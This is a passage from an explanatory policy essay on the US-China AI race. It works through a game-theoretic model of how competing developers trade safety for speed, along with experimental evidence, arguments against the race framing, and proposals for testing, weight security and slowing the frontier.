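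An agreement between the United States and China would for now cover nearly all the important developers, but it might not be enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at human-level AI in 37 countries, and warns that the least cautious of them could determine the outcome. This is a stronger version of the fourth premise, but few of those projects could afford to train a frontier model.

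### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, analyzes when competing teams would take risks they would rather avoid. In its model, *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

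A team values its own working AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's working AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds. At *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which is close to what Bessent said about China winning.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of finishing first rises by ε/µ, and finishing first is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival do so. Against this, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now has an extra risk ε of disaster. It stops cutting safety when gain and loss are equal:

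*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*).

When µ is larger than *en*, teams choose complete safety. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. The table gives the risk of disaster in other cases where µ = 1, calculated from the formulas in the report.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Everybody's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
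| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

The race is safer when there are fewer teams and less enmity between them. Surprisingly, it is more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities, because the leading team then takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the level of enmity, so a team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

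Armstrong and colleagues did not work out what happens if a law binds only one team, but the result can be derived from their assumptions. Suppose that, in the first case in the table, a law holds an American team to complete safety while a Chinese team remains free to choose its own safety level, *s*. The Chinese team then finishes first with probability 1 − *s*²/2, so its chance of building a working AI is *s*(1 − *s*²/2). That chance is highest when *s* is about 0.82, up from 0.5. The Chinese team also becomes more careful because a rival that takes every precaution is easier to beat, which leaves it with less need to give up safety for speed.

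The American team then finishes first only a third of the time. But its AI always works, so its chance of building a working AI first rises from 25 to 33 percent, and the risk of disaster falls from 50 to 12 percent. This contradicts both the fourth premise and the conclusion. But if µ is 0.2, so that cutting corners counts for much more than skill, the bound team's chance falls from 5 percent to less than 3. The disagreement about rules is therefore partly about µ. America can be careful without hurting its chances if talent and chips mostly decide who is ahead, but not if haste does.

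The calculation also holds only if the Chinese team believes the American team will keep its precautions. A public law with penalties is easier to believe than a voluntary promise that a company could drop in secret.

Parts of the model fit the present contest well. There are few leading developers, they can see each other's capabilities on public leaderboards, and OpenAI executives reportedly pressed for faster testing despite internal warnings. But the model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas companies now release new models every few weeks and can learn from accidents such as the Hugging Face hack. It draws every team's capability from the same range, although American companies have far more computing power. It also considers only information about capability, so it leaves out audits that show each company how careful its rivals are, which could make everyone safer.

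*To regulate or not* (2019) extends the idea to a race of many steps, in which careful developers spend more and move more slowly at each step. The paper can therefore treat short and long races separately. People who expect powerful AI within two years are in effect arguing about a different race from people who expect it in twenty, and a small delay is much harder to make up in the shorter race.

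People in an experiment behaved roughly as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes pairs of participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice was faster and paid more immediately, but it increased the risk to the player's own payoff, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers found that early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind could all lead to unsafe development, and that a taste for risk alone did not fully explain it. They recommend reducing competitive pressure. However, players risked only their own payoffs, while a laboratory that causes a disaster also harms everyone else.

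### Doubts about the race itself

Those who favour racing often describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that racing brings smaller benefits than its supporters think, adds to the risk of catastrophe and makes the opponent more likely to race too. If they are right, each country would prefer restraint as long as it expected restraint from the other. The two governments would then need to trust each other, which is hard when neither can inspect the other's data centres.

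In a 2025 paper that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, Cambridge University researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a U.S.-China race for global dominance largely "a fiction". A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he finds that almost only Westerners tell the story in its strong form. He adds that many of them benefit from it through investments or looser rules. He writes that there is a race to human-level AI, but that it is mainly between American companies.

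If OpenAI is mostly worried about competition from Anthropic and Google, a federal rule that slowed all three equally would remove much of the pressure to cut corners without changing which company is ahead. China would gain only if the rule delayed the American companies by more than their lead.

But the fourth premise doesn't depend on China racing for dominance. A Chinese company that only wants customers can still overtake an American company that has slowed down, and the Chinese government could then use its model. The evidence has also changed since Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote. American and Chinese measurements differ, but Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier for more than a year. His argument about motives is a good reason to examine who benefits from talk of a race, but it doesn't show that China would stay behind.

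### How rules could protect the lead

Others argue that binding rules would make the lead safer. Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, and in a June 2026 essay he proposed mandatory technical testing modeled on that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies planes before they carry passengers.

Trust in a country's regulator can help its companies sell abroad, as it has in aviation. For decades other countries largely accepted American certification, which helped Boeing sell planes. But the Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China then grounded the model before the United States did, most of the world followed, and Boeing could not deliver the plane for well over a year. It lost far more time after the crashes than weak oversight had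 saved it before them. AI errors may be harder to trace, and a hospital in Brazil may never find out which model caused one. But a visible disaster that people traced to an American model could have a similar effect on sales.

Clear rules would also protect customers from sudden decisions. On the day Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that its wide discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic, Newsday reported. A statute with published criteria would make that harder, provided it also limited the export power that officials used against Fable 5 ten days after the order.

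The argument from public trust is weaker. American companies need permission to build data centres, and ABC News reported that many communities are trying to block them while politicians of both parties distance themselves from the projects. If this opposition stops enough construction, it will reduce the lead in computing power more than any safety test would. But people near the sites complain mostly about farmland, water and electricity bills, which an audit for hacking ability would not address.

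Security rules are the most likely to protect the lead. A thief who copied the weights of the newest American model would eliminate that model's entire lead in a day, whereas a 30-day review would take away only part of it. Companies have their own reasons to guard their weights, but when China gets a company's model, the company bears only part of the loss and the country bears the rest, so companies will tend to spend less on security than the country would want. A binding standard for guarding weights would require some spending and slow down some employees, who could no longer copy files freely. Someone who accepts the first two premises of the argument against rules has a strong reason to want such a standard.

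### Slowing down by the length of the lead

Many people who want rules value a lead mainly because it gives its holder time. A company six months ahead of its rivals can stop for two months to fix a fault in its model, while a company level with them can't. Similarly, in the formula Δ/*e*, the leading team's safety depends on its distance from the second.

Amodei takes this view. Bauschard recounts his argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. Amodei also wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. These claims are hard to reconcile because a lead of three to eight months is shorter than a year. To get the rest of that time, either chip controls would have to lengthen the lead or China would have to slow down too, and Beijing's reply shows how chip controls can make a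 Chinese slowdown harder to achieve.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a general control on how fast the frontier advances. The first three need not slow anyone much. The speed limits are meant to, and the third premise applies fully to them. Amodei still rejects a pause because he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

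Under current policy, the voluntary review and the trusted partners' head start use up a little of the United States' lead. Almost all of that time goes to protection against hacking, and the order does not require developers to use it to find out whether their models can be controlled.

Sacks told the companies that they could slow down whenever they liked and should stop pretending to need permission. But a company that slows down alone loses customers, which is why Amodei asked for coordination. He noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, which the administration has not offered for a slowdown.

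Trump's alternative is to keep the lead and rely on it. He told reporters that winning would itself help with the risks. This has some merit, because the best models are also among the best tools for finding flaws and defending networks. But a country that plans to use its lead in an emergency has to decide at some point that the emergency has come. The administration has not named any test result or real-world event that would make it slow American developers for more than a month.
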